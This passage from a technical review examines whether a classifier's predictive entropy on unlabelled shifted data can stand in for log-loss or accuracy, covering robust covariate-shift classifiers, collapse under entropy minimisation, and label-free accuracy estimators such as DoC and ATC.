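Unregularised logistic regression has the same property on its training data. Liu and Ziebart also show that importance-weighted logistic regression is a special case of their method, in which the adversary has to match weighted source averages on the target. If those weighted averages were exact, the model's entropy would equal its target log-loss too. But they depend on the few most heavily weighted cases, whereas the robust classifier needs only ordinary source averages, which can be estimated well from a moderate sample.

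### Sampling error and other ways to break the bound

Sample averages are inexact, so Liu and colleagues allow the classifier's source averages to differ from the measured ones by up to a slack δ. If the true source averages are within δ of the measured ones with probability at least 1 − α, the entropy bound holds with at least that probability too. The slack corresponds to regularisation in training.

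The slack allows the classifier to be less certain. With a slack of 0.05 in the example, it matches a class 1 share of 75% instead of 80%. Its entropy rises to 0.940 bits and its log-loss to 0.915, so the entropy is now strictly larger.

The slack has to cover all the averages at once, but in their experiments Liu and colleagues set it separately for each average, from that average's 95% interval. The Iris flower data had 15 averages. If their errors were independent, all 15 would fall within the slack only 46% of the time.

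The bound also fails if the label probabilities change. A robust classifier trained at Amsterdam UMC to match the outcome rate of each patient group would predict 2.2% for cardiac surgery patients and 9.2% for the others. On OLVG's patients its entropy would be 0.269 bits, which would not look unusual to the evaluator, but its log-loss would be 0.359 bits because the outcome was more common in both groups there.

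Wrong density ratios are just as harmful. Someone who missed the shift in the two-type example would set r to 1 everywhere and get the logistic regression in the table, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits and a log-loss of up to 1.922 bits. Liu and colleagues note that too narrow an estimate of the source density makes the classifier needlessly uncertain, while too broad an estimate makes the guarantee unlikely to hold. If the estimate of the target density is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the actual target. A partial check is whether r(x) averages 1 over the target inputs, as it should if they include every kind of source input.

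### The first experiments

Liu and Ziebart tested the classifier in the experiment already mentioned, with 50 biased source samples from each of four binary datasets: Mushroom, Car, Tic-tac-toe and Nursery. The target samples were unbiased. All methods used each input and its square as features. Logistic regression, weighted or not, needed heavy regularisation to avoid extreme losses, while the robust classifier needed only a little.

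The robust classifier had a significantly lower average log-loss than the uniform baseline of 1 bit on all four datasets, including the three on which both kinds of logistic regression did worse than the baseline. On the fourth, Nursery, both kinds of logistic regression did better than the robust classifier. The patterns they had learned from the biased source happened to hold on the target too, so the robust classifier's caution only made its predictions less informative. Even on Car, weighted logistic regression did better than the robust classifier in some of the 50 repetitions.

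These results probably somewhat favour methods that use density ratios. Liu and Ziebart based their estimates partly on the sampling rule they had used to create the bias, which an evaluator would not normally know. They also limited how extreme the ratios could get.

In 2015, Liu and colleagues used the bound to decide which inputs to label next. A common strategy is to label the input with the highest entropy. The labelled inputs then form a biased source, and the full pool is the target. With ordinary logistic regression, this strategy gave a significantly higher log-loss than random labelling throughout the first 20 labels on two of four datasets, because it kept selecting inputs near a decision boundary that was in the wrong place. With the robust classifier, log-loss stayed below 1 bit from the start and was as good as or better than that of the other methods. The robust classifier's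 entropy was a more useful guide because it was high where the labels were really in doubt.

### Does a richer set of features tighten the bound?

With few features, the robust classifier can match the source averages by making confident predictions on inputs that are rare in the target distribution and uncertain predictions on the rest. Adding features limits this. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the method to kernels in their 2017 paper. Kernels compare pairs of cases, which makes it practical to use very many features.

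Liu and colleagues argue that more features also make entropy a tighter bound on log-loss. The earlier illustration doesn't show this. Richer features lowered both measures, but entropy exceeded log-loss by 0.19 bits before and 0.20 bits after. They point to a second comparison on the same data, in which the gap was largest with a Gaussian kernel, smaller with a second-order polynomial kernel, and smallest with a third-order one.

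Extra features can move the difference between entropy and log-loss in either direction, though it may well have shrunk in that comparison. The formula for L gives entropy minus log-loss as θ·(c − ĉ) nats, where c now stands for the true source averages and ĉ for those the classifier's predictions produce. The difference depends on the slack and the size of the multipliers, and with exact averages it is zero for any number of features. In the two-type example with true shares of 90% and 40%, adding the class 1 share within type A as a second feature lets the classifier recover both shares, and entropy and log-loss fall together from 0.911 to 0.871 bits.

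A better reason to use kernels is that they let the classifier learn more as the source sample grows. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently flexible kernel and accurate density ratios, the classifier's log-loss on the target approaches the lowest possible value as that sample grows.

### Bits gained and accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared the robust classifier with ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression on six tasks. They tested a linear and a kernel version of each method and repeated the experiments 20 times per task. For Vehicle, Segment and Sat, they created the shift by biased sampling. For Abalone, they trained on infant shellfish and tested on adults, and for MNIST's handwritten digits, they added noise to the test images. The table gives their average log-losses as bits gained over the uniform baseline, with accuracy in brackets.

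| Task | Baseline (bits) | Kernel robust | Linear robust | Kernel logistic | Linear logistic | Kernel weighted | Linear weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2 | 0.08 (38%) | 0.06 (36%) | −14.41 (37%) | −6.15 (36%) | −85.69 (33%) | −2.94 (28%) |
| Segment | 2.807 | 0.28 (71%) | 0.26 (67%) | −6.81 (70%) | −1.56 (68%) | −80.94 (37%) | −1.20 (36%) |
| Sat | 2.807 | 0.37 (33%) | 0.24 (10%) | −202.46 (30%) | −10.46 (10%) | −108.76 (28%) | −6.14 (16%) |
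| Abalone | 1.585 | 0.00 (46%) | −0.01 (48%) | −6.94 (43%) | −7.15 (47%) | −5.33 (42%) | −0.51 (39%) |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 1 | 0.61 (88%) | 0.52 (87%) | 0.54 (86%) | 0.16 (75%) | 0.59 (86%) | 0.40 (85%) |
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 1 | 0.58 (87%) | 0.45 (86%) | 0.56 (85%) | 0.20 (71%) | 0.51 (86%) | 0.41 (83%) |

The baseline for Sat uses the seven classes the paper lists. The public satellite dataset of that size is usually described as having six classes, because one of its seven categories has no examples. With six classes, every gain in that row would be 0.22 bits lower, and the linear robust classifier would gain only 0.01 bits.

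On Vehicle, kernel logistic regression has a log-loss of 16.41 bits and the kernel robust classifier 1.92, but their accuracies are almost equal (37% and 38%). They differ mainly in how confident their wrong predictions are. On Abalone, the robust classifiers have log-losses of 1.58 and 1.59 bits, practically the same as the baseline, but accuracies of 46% and 48%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, although always choosing the most common class might do better.

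Near-uniform probabilities can still produce useful labels because r(x) multiplies the scores of all classes by the same number. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, point out that this factor changes a prediction's confidence but not which class comes first. A very small r(x) makes the probabilities almost equal without changing their order. That order can also be bad. On Sat, the linear robust classifier was right only 10% of the time, less often than random guessing.

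### Safety and uninformative predictions

The robust classifier avoided the enormous losses of its competitors in these tests, but the uniform prediction also avoids them and needs no data. The robust classifier beat the uniform prediction by less than a tenth of a bit on Vehicle and did not beat it on Abalone.

On Segment, caution made the kernel robust classifier's forecasts much less informative than they could have been. The classifier was right 71% of the time. Giving its chosen class a probability of 0.71 and dividing the rest equally among the other six would gain 1.19 bits, compared with the 0.28 bits the classifier actually gained, though choosing 0.71 requires target labels. On Vehicle, the same calculation gives only 0.06 bits, so the forecasts there were uninformative mostly because the classifier predicted the labels poorly.

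The problem is also easier to avoid than the competitors' losses suggest. Mixing any classifier's predictions equally with the uniform prediction limits the loss on a four-class task to 3 bits per case. Kernel logistic regression's loss on Vehicle would then exceed the baseline's by at most 1 bit instead of 14.41. This crude fix has no entropy bound, but it suggests that most of the difference in the table comes from a small number of extreme probabilities or from very poor regularisation.

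The uniform prediction is a strange default for rare outcomes. Maasstad has no cardiac surgery patients, so a robust classifier trained on its records would give every cardiac surgery patient at Amsterdam UMC a 50% risk of readmission or death. Its log-loss on these patients would be 1 bit each, compared with 0.153 bits for always forecasting their actual rate of 2.2%. The entropy bound would hold, but the forecasts would be useless for deciding whom to keep in intensive care.

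The method therefore suits a target distribution where confident errors are very harmful and no labels are available to detect them. Its advantage in log-loss matters much less if people use only the predicted class or can label even a modest sample.

### Features that change less than others

The density ratio of a whole input can be close to zero even when only part of the input has changed. For this reason, Liu and Ziebart (2017) describe the original method as too conservative for inputs with many dimensions in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*. They divide the input into parts called views. For a view whose distribution is similar on source and target, they replace the full ratio r(x) with the ratio for that view alone, which is usually closer to 1.

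They tested this on documents in six categories, machine-translated into several languages. In one task, the classifier was trained on the English and French versions of documents and tested on German and French ones. Since the change from English to German made source and target easy to tell apart, the original method gave nearly uniform predictions and didn't use what it could have learned from the French text. Across four such tasks, the original method's log-loss was 0.04 to 0.20 bits below the baseline of 2.585, while the version with views was 0.62 to 0.89 bits below it. Ordinary and weighted logistic regression had log-losses between 6 and 13 bits.

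To use a view's own ratio, however, Liu and Ziebart have to measure its source averages with importance weights for the rest of the input. This brings back part of the sampling error that the original method avoided.

The entropy bound can fail in practice. On Spam, a binary dataset, the original robust classifier had an average log-loss of 1.804 bits. A binary classifier's entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so the log-loss exceeded the entropy by at least 0.80 bits. Yet the 2017 kernel paper states that robust log-losses stay within the uniform baseline. The theory agrees, because uniform predictions never lose more than log₂ K bits, so the value of the game can't be higher than that.

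At least one of the assumptions must therefore have been wrong. The source samples had only 100 cases with 57 inputs each, and Liu and Ziebart estimated the density ratios with logistic regression, so sampling error and wrong ratios are both plausible causes. With views, the log-loss on Spam fell to 0.853 bits. This example is a reason for caution about relying on the bound with many inputs and few source cases.

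### A version for deep networks

Early versions needed a separate density estimate, which is difficult for images. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that trains a second network alongside the classifier to tell source images from target images. The second network's output supplies the ratio in the formula. The method also includes regularisation that discourages very high confidence.

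Wang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNetV2, grouping the images by how often people had matched them to their class. On the least often matched images, its expected calibration error was 0.013, compared with 0.269 for an ordinary network and 0.262 after temperature scaling. On three other image collections, the method tended to be underconfident but was better calibrated than the alternatives. It also gave lower ratios to images that people found harder.

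The entropy bound does not carry over to this version, because the theorem requires true density ratios. Training also adjusts the ratios to improve classification, so Wang and colleagues warn that they may not match the true ratios and advise against using them where true ratios are required. The calibration results are encouraging, but they are empirical results on these datasets, and an evaluator who wants a limit on log-loss still needs target labels.

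### Double weighting and recent work

The robust formula can also make a classifier overconfident. If a kind of input is ten times as common on the source as on the target, r(x) is 10, and the formula turns even a slight preference for one class in the scores into near certainty. The bound would still hold if the averages and ratios were exact, but a small error in either can cause a large log-loss.

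Segovia-Martín and colleagues limit this by weighting both source and target. For some constant C, they set the source weight to β(x) = min(t(x)/s(x), C) and scale certainty on the target by α(x) = min(C s(x)/t(x), 1). With C = 2, an input that is ten times as common on the target as on the source gets a source weight of 2 instead of 10, and its scores shrink to a fifth. For an input ten times as common on the source, α(x) is 1 instead of 10. A large enough C turns the method into ordinary importance weighting, and a smaller one gives steadier estimates but less certain predictions.

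Training also produces an upper bound on the target loss. For log-loss, the algebra behind the original bound shows that this bound equals the classifier's own target entropy. It holds if the margins allowed around the measured averages are at least as large as the true errors. However, the practical algorithm uses the smallest margins that at least one label distribution can satisfy, so they are not guaranteed to be large enough. It then picks the value of C with the lowest bound, which makes the final bound more likely to be too low. Segovia-Martín and colleagues describe the bound as approximate in general.

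The method had the lowest error rate, alone or tied, in 17 of 21 tests. On five tasks with newsgroup messages, where the test messages came from a different period, its error rate was between 11% and 22%, compared with 40% to 42% for the original robust method. These error rates don't measure how close entropy was to log-loss.

More recent work on the same idea has moved towards bounding the error rate. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers that minimise the highest error probability over all distributions consistent with the measured averages. Training gives an upper bound on classification error without a separate test set, but again only if the true distribution is among those allowed. The bound applies to the distribution of the training samples, so a hospital that used such a classifier on a different patient population could not rely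 on it without adjusting for the shift.

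## What entropy misses when the target has no labels

An ordinary classifier has no bound like the robust classifier's, but many people still treat low entropy on an unlabelled target as a sign of accuracy. They are often right, but when a classifier has low entropy and is inaccurate, its log-loss is usually higher than its entropy, so entropy makes it look better than it is.

### The case for entropy

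If a classifier is calibrated on the target, its average entropy equals its log-loss. Even without calibration, classifiers tend to be right more often on low-entropy inputs. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested a network on ImageNet photographs with added noise. The 45% of images the network classified correctly had an average entropy of 1.85 (probably in nats). The average for all images was 2.84, which implies about 3.65 for the misclassified ones.

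Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Federated Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Scaled Entropy Attention*, use entropy to combine models from organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation trains a model on its own labelled source data and sends it to a server, which has only unlabelled target inputs. The server computes each model's average entropy on those inputs, then averages the models' parameters, weighting each model in proportion to one over the square of its average entropy.

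The test used OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 kinds of objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Three of these styles served as sources and the fourth as the target. Equal weights gave an average accuracy of 76.0%, weights of one over entropy gave 78.6%, and squaring those weights gave 80.0%. Most of the gain came from one target, art, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.9%. On clip art it fell from 71.7% to 71.3%.

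Abedi and colleagues describe accuracy as inversely related to entropy, and in one formula as inversely proportional to it. The formula can't be literally true. A calibrated binary classifier with 80% accuracy can have an entropy of 0.722 bits, and one with 90% accuracy can have 0.469 bits, but inverse proportionality would give the second classifier an accuracy of 123%. Their theoretical argument assumes that every model is well calibrated on the target, which is a strong assumption because a shift often destroys calibration.

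The three equally accurate classifiers compared earlier give their predicted class probabilities of 0.8, 0.99 and 0.6. Weighting them by one over entropy would give 84% of the total weight to the classifier that predicts 0.99, and squaring the weights would raise its share to 98%, although its log-loss is by far the highest. The OfficeHome models shared a frozen image network and a training procedure, so their entropies may have differed mainly because some sources matched the target better than others. Models from different vendors could differ in entropy simply because one is more overconfident.

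### When only the labels change

Predictive entropy does not use the labels, so it stays the same when only the label probabilities change. The classifier that always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has a log-loss and an entropy of 0.722 bits. Swapping the two labels on the target lowers its accuracy to 20% and raises its log-loss to 1.922 bits, but leaves its entropy at 0.722 bits.

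A complete swap is rare outside coding errors, but smaller changes also alter the loss without altering the entropy. The earlier forecast of a 10% risk for every patient at Amsterdam UMC has a loss-entropy gap of −0.13 bits. If a more cautious readmission policy raised the outcome rate from 5.9% to 20% among the same patients, the gap would become 0.32 bits with the same predictions.

Entropy is the expected log-loss of a classifier if the labels followed its predicted probabilities. If they don't, a binary classifier that always gives its predicted class a probability m can have any log-loss from −log₂ m to −log₂(1 − m). This range is 0.32 to 2.32 bits for m = 0.8, and 0.014 to 6.64 bits for m = 0.99. A more certain classifier therefore has a wider range of possible log-loss, and its worst case is much worse.

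The same argument applies to any other number computed only from the predictions, such as average confidence. A covariate shift can change entropy because it changes the inputs. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, entropy rises by as much as log-loss because the classifier predicts the true probabilities.

### Impossibility results

Adding labelled source data does not solve the problem unless something connects the source labels to the target labels. Two possible targets could have the same inputs but opposite labels, with the same source data in both cases. Any method that uses only source data and target inputs would then have the same information in both cases and give the same estimate. If the classifier's accuracy is 80% on one target and 20% on the other, an accuracy estimate is wrong by at least 30 percentage points for one of them, and a log-loss estimate is wrong by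 at least 0.6 bits for one of them.

Under covariate shift, source data can determine the label probabilities of target inputs that also occur in the source, but not of inputs that never occur there. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) considers two conditions weaker than overlap between source and target inputs: the available classifiers cannot easily tell source inputs from target inputs, and at least one of those classifiers has low error on both distributions. The paper proves that, without target labels, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed when covariate shift is combined with only one of these conditions.

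Similar inputs are not enough. Suppose the source consists of evenly spaced points on a line, all in class 1, and the target consists of the points halfway between them, all in class 2. A classifier that splits the line at a single threshold can hardly tell the two sets apart. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both sets, but the source label, class 1, is wrong for every target point.

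These results are consistent with the methods in the previous two sections. Each method makes an assumption about the labels, such as overlap with unchanged label probabilities or independent views, that cannot be confirmed from the target inputs alone.

### Collapse

In a collapse, a classifier predicts the same class for nearly every input. Suppose a ten-class model assigns probability 0.99 to the same class for every input and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the others. Its entropy is 0.11 bits. On a target with balanced classes, its accuracy is 10% and its log-loss is about 8.8 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for the uniform baseline. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives collapse as a case in which entropy fails as a score for choosing between models.

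Comparing two entropies can reveal a collapse. Let p̄ be the average of the predictions p₁, ..., pₙ on n inputs. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, use the difference

H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

which they call batch mutual information. It measures how much the predictions differ between inputs, and it is zero when they are all the same. If the classifier is calibrated on the target, p̄ matches the class frequencies and average entropy equals log-loss, so the difference equals the bits gained over the class frequencies. Without calibration there is no such guarantee.

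The table shows this check for ten-class models. Every model except the uniform one gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The working model is right 99% of the time. In the skewed target, one class makes up 91% of the inputs and the other nine make up 1% each.

| Model and target | Average entropy (bits) | Entropy of average prediction (bits) | Difference | Accuracy | Log-loss (bits) |
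|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, balanced | 0.11 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 99% | 0.11 |
| Working, balanced, class names mixed up | 0.11 | 3.32 | 3.21 | 0.1% | 9.80 |
| Collapsed, balanced | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 10% | 8.83 |
| Uniform, balanced | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 | 10% | 3.32 |
| Working, skewed | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 99% | 0.11 |
| Collapsed on the common class, skewed | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 91% | 0.90 |

The check separates the collapsed model from the working one on the balanced target, but it can't detect mixed-up class names. It can also mislead when the classes are skewed. The working model's average prediction has an entropy of only 0.78 bits on the skewed target, so an evaluator who expects about 3.32 bits would suspect a collapse. A model that predicts all ten classes equally often would raise no suspicion there, although at least 81% of its answers would be wrong.

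Knowing the target's class frequencies helps, because if a model predicts a class more often than it occurs, at least the excess predictions must be wrong. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital. On images from another hospital, it classified 85.0% as normal when only 49.6% were. At least 35.4% of its predictions were therefore wrong, so its accuracy was at most 64.6%.

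The sample must also be large enough to contain the classes. If a model is nearly certain about each of 64 images, its average prediction has an entropy of at most about 6 bits. This is true even if the model can recognise 1,000 equally common classes and its average prediction over many images would have an entropy of 9.97 bits. A batch in which most images show the same class is also misleading, even if the classes are balanced over the whole target. Evaluators should therefore average over as much of the target as possible.

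Vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Kang and Guo trace collapse in these models to a loss of variety in the internal image features. Adding strong noise to CIFAR-10 images raised the average cosine similarity between the features of different images from 0.79 to 0.92. They prove that if all features are close enough to one direction, the model gives most of the probability to a single class. However, the proof assumes much greater similarity than they measured. With an average cosine of 0.92, some features are at least 0.29 from any common direction, so for the proof to apply, the winning class would need a lead of more than 0.57 in cosine similarity, which is implausibly large for such models. The evidence that collapse does occur therefore comes from the experiments, while the proof shows how it can.

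### High confidence far from the training data

A classifier can also be very certain about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for a large family of networks in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019). A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of such units is linear within each of many regions. If one multiplies an input x by a growing number α, the result eventually stays in a single region, where the score of class k is

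αaₖ + bₖ

with constants aₖ and bₖ. The differences between the scores then grow with α. Unless several classes tie for the largest aₖ, one class's probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero.

With two classes whose scores differ by 0.5α, the favoured class has a probability of 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 10, and entropy falls from 0.84 to 0.058 bits. If both classes are equally likely at α = 10, the expected log-loss is 3.62 bits, which is 3.56 bits higher than the entropy.

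Photographs cannot get arbitrarily far from the training data because their pixel values are bounded, but Hein and colleagues also observed high confidence on noise images and on images from other datasets. Hospital measurements can be much further away. If a model is trained with creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and another hospital records it in micromoles per litre, the model receives values about 88 times as large. The proof does not cover networks that rescale their internal values for each input, as transformers do, though these networks can still be overconfident.

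Hein and colleagues proposed training networks to be uncertain about noise images and similar inputs. This lowers confidence on the kinds of unfamiliar inputs used in training but cannot guarantee low confidence on every other kind. The predictions of the robust classifier in the previous section do become uniform where the source has no inputs, as long as its density ratios are correct.

### Classes absent from training

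In *GMM-COMET*, Schlachter and Yang (2026) distinguish targets that lack some source classes, targets that contain new ones, and targets that do both. Log-loss is still defined when classes are missing, but an ordinary classifier can look partly collapsed because it rarely predicts the missing classes.

New classes, such as COVID-19 pneumonia for a classifier trained before the disease appeared, are worse because the classifier has no probability for them, so log-loss is undefined. If the evaluator counts the missing probability as zero, a single such input makes the average infinite. The evaluator can report log-loss for the known classes together with the share of inputs from new ones, or add an "unknown" class to the classifier. Log-loss is then finite as long as the classifier never gives the "unknown" class zero probability on an input from a new class.

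Average entropy is still defined when the target includes a new class, and it can fall. Suppose inputs from known classes have an average entropy of 0.70 bits and those from the new class have 0.10. If 20% of the target belongs to the new class, the overall average is 0.58 bits. The target looks easier, although the classifier must be wrong on at least the 20% of inputs that belong to the new class.

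Some methods that Schlachter and Yang discuss reject an input as unknown if the entropy of its prediction is above a threshold. This works when the classifier's predictions on new classes are uncertain, but it misses inputs that closely resemble a known class, such as a new kind of pneumonia that looks like an old one. It can also reject inputs from known classes that are hard to tell apart. Their own method instead measures how well an input's features fit the clusters of the known classes, and it leaves out inputs with an intermediate fit when adapting the model.

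### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

A prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, whatever the reason for the prediction. The input may be ambiguous, so that half of all patients with that input have the outcome. Or the input may be unfamiliar, and the classifier had too little training data to estimate the probability accurately. More training data would help with the unfamiliar input, but it would help with the ambiguous one only if the data included new measurements.

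Several networks trained separately on the same task can help tell the two apart. For one input, let p₁, ..., p_M be the predictions of M networks and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

This is the same equation as in the check for collapse, but here it averages over networks for one input instead of over inputs for one network. The last term measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks both give class 1 a probability of 0.5, their average prediction has 1 bit of entropy, all of it from their individual uncertainty. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but 0.92 of the 1 bit comes from disagreement.

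Averaging also guarantees a log-loss no higher than the networks' average log-loss, whichever label is true. The networks that predict 0.99 and 0.01 have an average loss of 3.33 bits, but their averaged prediction has a loss of 1 bit. The averaged prediction is at least as uncertain as the networks are on average. The log-loss guarantee fits the results of Ovadia and colleagues, whose ensembles had a lower log-loss than single networks on corrupted images.

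Measuring disagreement between networks only partly solves this problem, because they learn from the same labels and often make the same mistakes. If two networks both assign probability 0.99 to the wrong class, they don't disagree, and the entropy is 0.081 bits. Disagreement also cannot change when only the labels change. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to check an input, but networks agreeing is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

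A check that takes less computation uses one network and several altered versions of an image. In *SENTRY*, Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020) apply random changes that should not affect the label and count how often the predicted class stays the same. They consider this more reliable than confidence, which can be badly calibrated after a shift. However, a collapsed model always passes this check because it gives every version the same class.

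### After entropy minimisation

Some methods adapt a classifier to an unlabelled target by minimising the entropy of its predictions there. The best-known is Tent, from 2020, which adjusts a small set of parameters in a network's normalisation layers as target inputs arrive. After such training, low entropy mainly shows that the minimisation worked.

For a binary classifier, let z be the difference between the two class scores, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the probability of class 1. In nats,

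dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A step that lowers entropy therefore moves z away from zero and raises the probability of the class the model already predicts, whether or not that class is correct. If the method changed each prediction separately, accuracy would stay the same. But all inputs share the same parameters, so making one prediction more certain can change the predicted class of another input and so raise or lower accuracy.

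Minimizing entropy on the target data often improves accuracy at first. Press and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network to noisy ImageNet images, then measured its accuracy on other images with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.38 percentage points, and it still rose by 10.50 when they adapted the network only on images it had initially misclassified. The gain therefore did not depend on reinforcing already correct predictions. The researchers attribute the gain to clustering, in which adaptation moves the features of similar images closer together.

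With more steps, accuracy falls again. In runs of 50,000 steps on three groups of corrupted images, the clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. But they stayed near the features of the training images at first and later drifted away. The turning point varied between datasets, and it cannot be identified from entropy because the method keeps lowering entropy in both phases.

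Nielen and colleagues argue that a collapse starts from an imbalance in predictions that the shift has already caused. Before adaptation, the network already classified 85.0% of another hospital's images as normal, and after entropy minimisation it classified all of them as normal. At a different hospital, it initially classified 62.8% as normal, and adaptation reduced this to 52.4%, closer to the true share of 49.8%. A network tested on foggy ImageNet photographs classified 25.5% of them as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, though only 0.2% showed one.

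Averages can hide these failures. Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the average accuracy of one type of network from 87.4% to 87.9%, but on many pairs accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance.

Kang and Guo found similar results for seven vision-language models, six of which collapsed under Tent on at least some kinds of corruption. Tent lowered the standard version of CLIP's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 44.7% to 24.0%, but raised it from 76.5% to 84.8% on images with weather effects. They also prove that if a model ranks the same class first for every input, that class has an average probability of at least 2^(−H̄), where H̄ is the average entropy in bits. With an average entropy of 0.1 bits, that probability is at least 93%. So once a shift has made the model rank one class first for every input, reducing the average entropy towards zero forces that class's average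 probability towards 100%.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), however, found no collapse in Tent's accuracy over 256 consecutive batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The length of the run, the model and the kind of shift all seem to affect whether accuracy collapses, so a stable run on one target is weak evidence of stability on another.

Several recent methods try to prevent collapse. *ZeroSiam* (2025) adds a small predictor to give the network two branches and updates only one. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adapts only on low-entropy inputs and looks for parameters where small changes have little effect on entropy. However, entropy may be unreliable under the shift, and confidently wrong predictions pass this filter. Prabhu and colleagues instead use agreement between predictions on altered versions of each image. They lower entropy where most versions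 agree and raise it where most disagree.

Other methods use the predicted class frequencies. Nielen and colleagues weight each input in inverse proportion to how often the network predicts its class. This prevented every collapse and raised average accuracy to 96.5% across hospital pairs. It works best when the classes are roughly balanced. On ImageNet images ordered so that each batch contained mostly one class, their default version reached 42.2% with a vision transformer, compared with 53.0% for Tent and 39.8% without adaptation.

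Kang and Guo train the model to increase batch mutual information while keeping its average prediction close to an estimate of the class frequencies. They found no collapse, and accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy with the true frequencies. But they deliberately move the estimated frequencies closer together, which probably helps on benchmarks with balanced classes. When the classes are strongly correlated in time, the method also needs a store of earlier inputs. Because the method optimises batch mutual information directly, a high value afterwards is not independent evidence that the model works.

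Adaptation can raise accuracy and still make the probabilities worse. Suppose a binary classifier gives its predicted class 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. After adaptation it gives 0.95 and is right 70% of the time. Entropy has fallen from 0.971 to 0.286 bits, but log-loss has risen from 0.971 to 1.35 bits. The main results of these studies are accuracies, so they do not rule this out. An evaluator should keep a copy of the original classifier, because its entropy on the target can carry some information that the adapted classifier's entropy has lost. Measuring whether adaptation improved log-loss requires target labels, and both versions should be scored on the same labelled sample.

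## Estimating accuracy and ranking models without target labels

Average entropy is measured in bits, but a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier may want to know what share of its predictions will be right. Several methods estimate that share from confidence or entropy on the unlabelled target, usually also using labelled source cases. Each assumes something about how certainty relates to errors on the target, because we cannot detect a change in the labels from predictions alone.

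### Average confidence and its change

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy on the target distribution is its average confidence there, where confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. This estimate is correct if the classifier is top-label calibrated on the target, because predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, are then right 80% of the time.

Average entropy does not determine accuracy, even when calibration is perfect. A calibrated binary classifier that assigns probability 0.8 to its predicted class on every input has an average entropy of 0.722 bits and is right 80% of the time. Another calibrated classifier could assign probability 1 to its predicted class on 27.8% of inputs and 0.5 to each class on the rest. Its average entropy would also be 0.722 bits, but its accuracy would be 63.9%.

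Networks are often overconfident, so their average confidence tends to overestimate their accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the difference of confidences (DoC), which is the drop in average confidence from source to target, and subtracts it from the accuracy on labelled source cases. If a classifier has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on the source, and 80% average confidence on the target, the estimate is 90 − 14 = 76%. This assumes that confidence exceeds accuracy by the same four points on both source and target.

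A second version drops that assumption but needs more labels. It uses several labelled datasets with known shifts to fit a straight line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. Difference of average entropy works the same way, with entropy in place of confidence. It always needs the fitted line, because entropy is measured in bits and a change in it can't be read directly as a change in accuracy.

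The OLVG model shows how simple confidence-based estimates can go wrong. If it gave no patient a risk above 50%, it predicted "no readmission" for everyone. Its average confidence was then 93.2% at OLVG and 90.0% at Amsterdam UMC, and its accuracy at OLVG was 93.1%. The estimated accuracy at Amsterdam UMC would be 90.0% using average confidence and 89.9% using DoC. The true accuracy there was 94.1%, so both estimates would have been lower than the OLVG accuracy when accuracy had in fact risen.

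### A threshold on confidence or entropy

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts uncertain predictions instead of averaging them. It has four steps:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled source cases that the classifier was not trained on. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Give each of these cases a score, which is either its confidence or its entropy with the sign reversed.
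3. Set the threshold so that 10% of the source cases fall below it, the same share as the errors.
4. Score the unlabelled target inputs. If 35% fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The predictions below the threshold don't all have to be wrong. For any threshold,

error rate = share below + share wrong but above − share right but below

The threshold was chosen so that the last two terms cancel on the source, and the method assumes that they also cancel on the target. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 target predictions are above the threshold, which gives an estimated accuracy of 65%, and that 100 of the 350 below it are right. The estimate is exact if 100 of the 650 predictions above the threshold are wrong. If 250 of them are wrong, the true accuracy is 50%.

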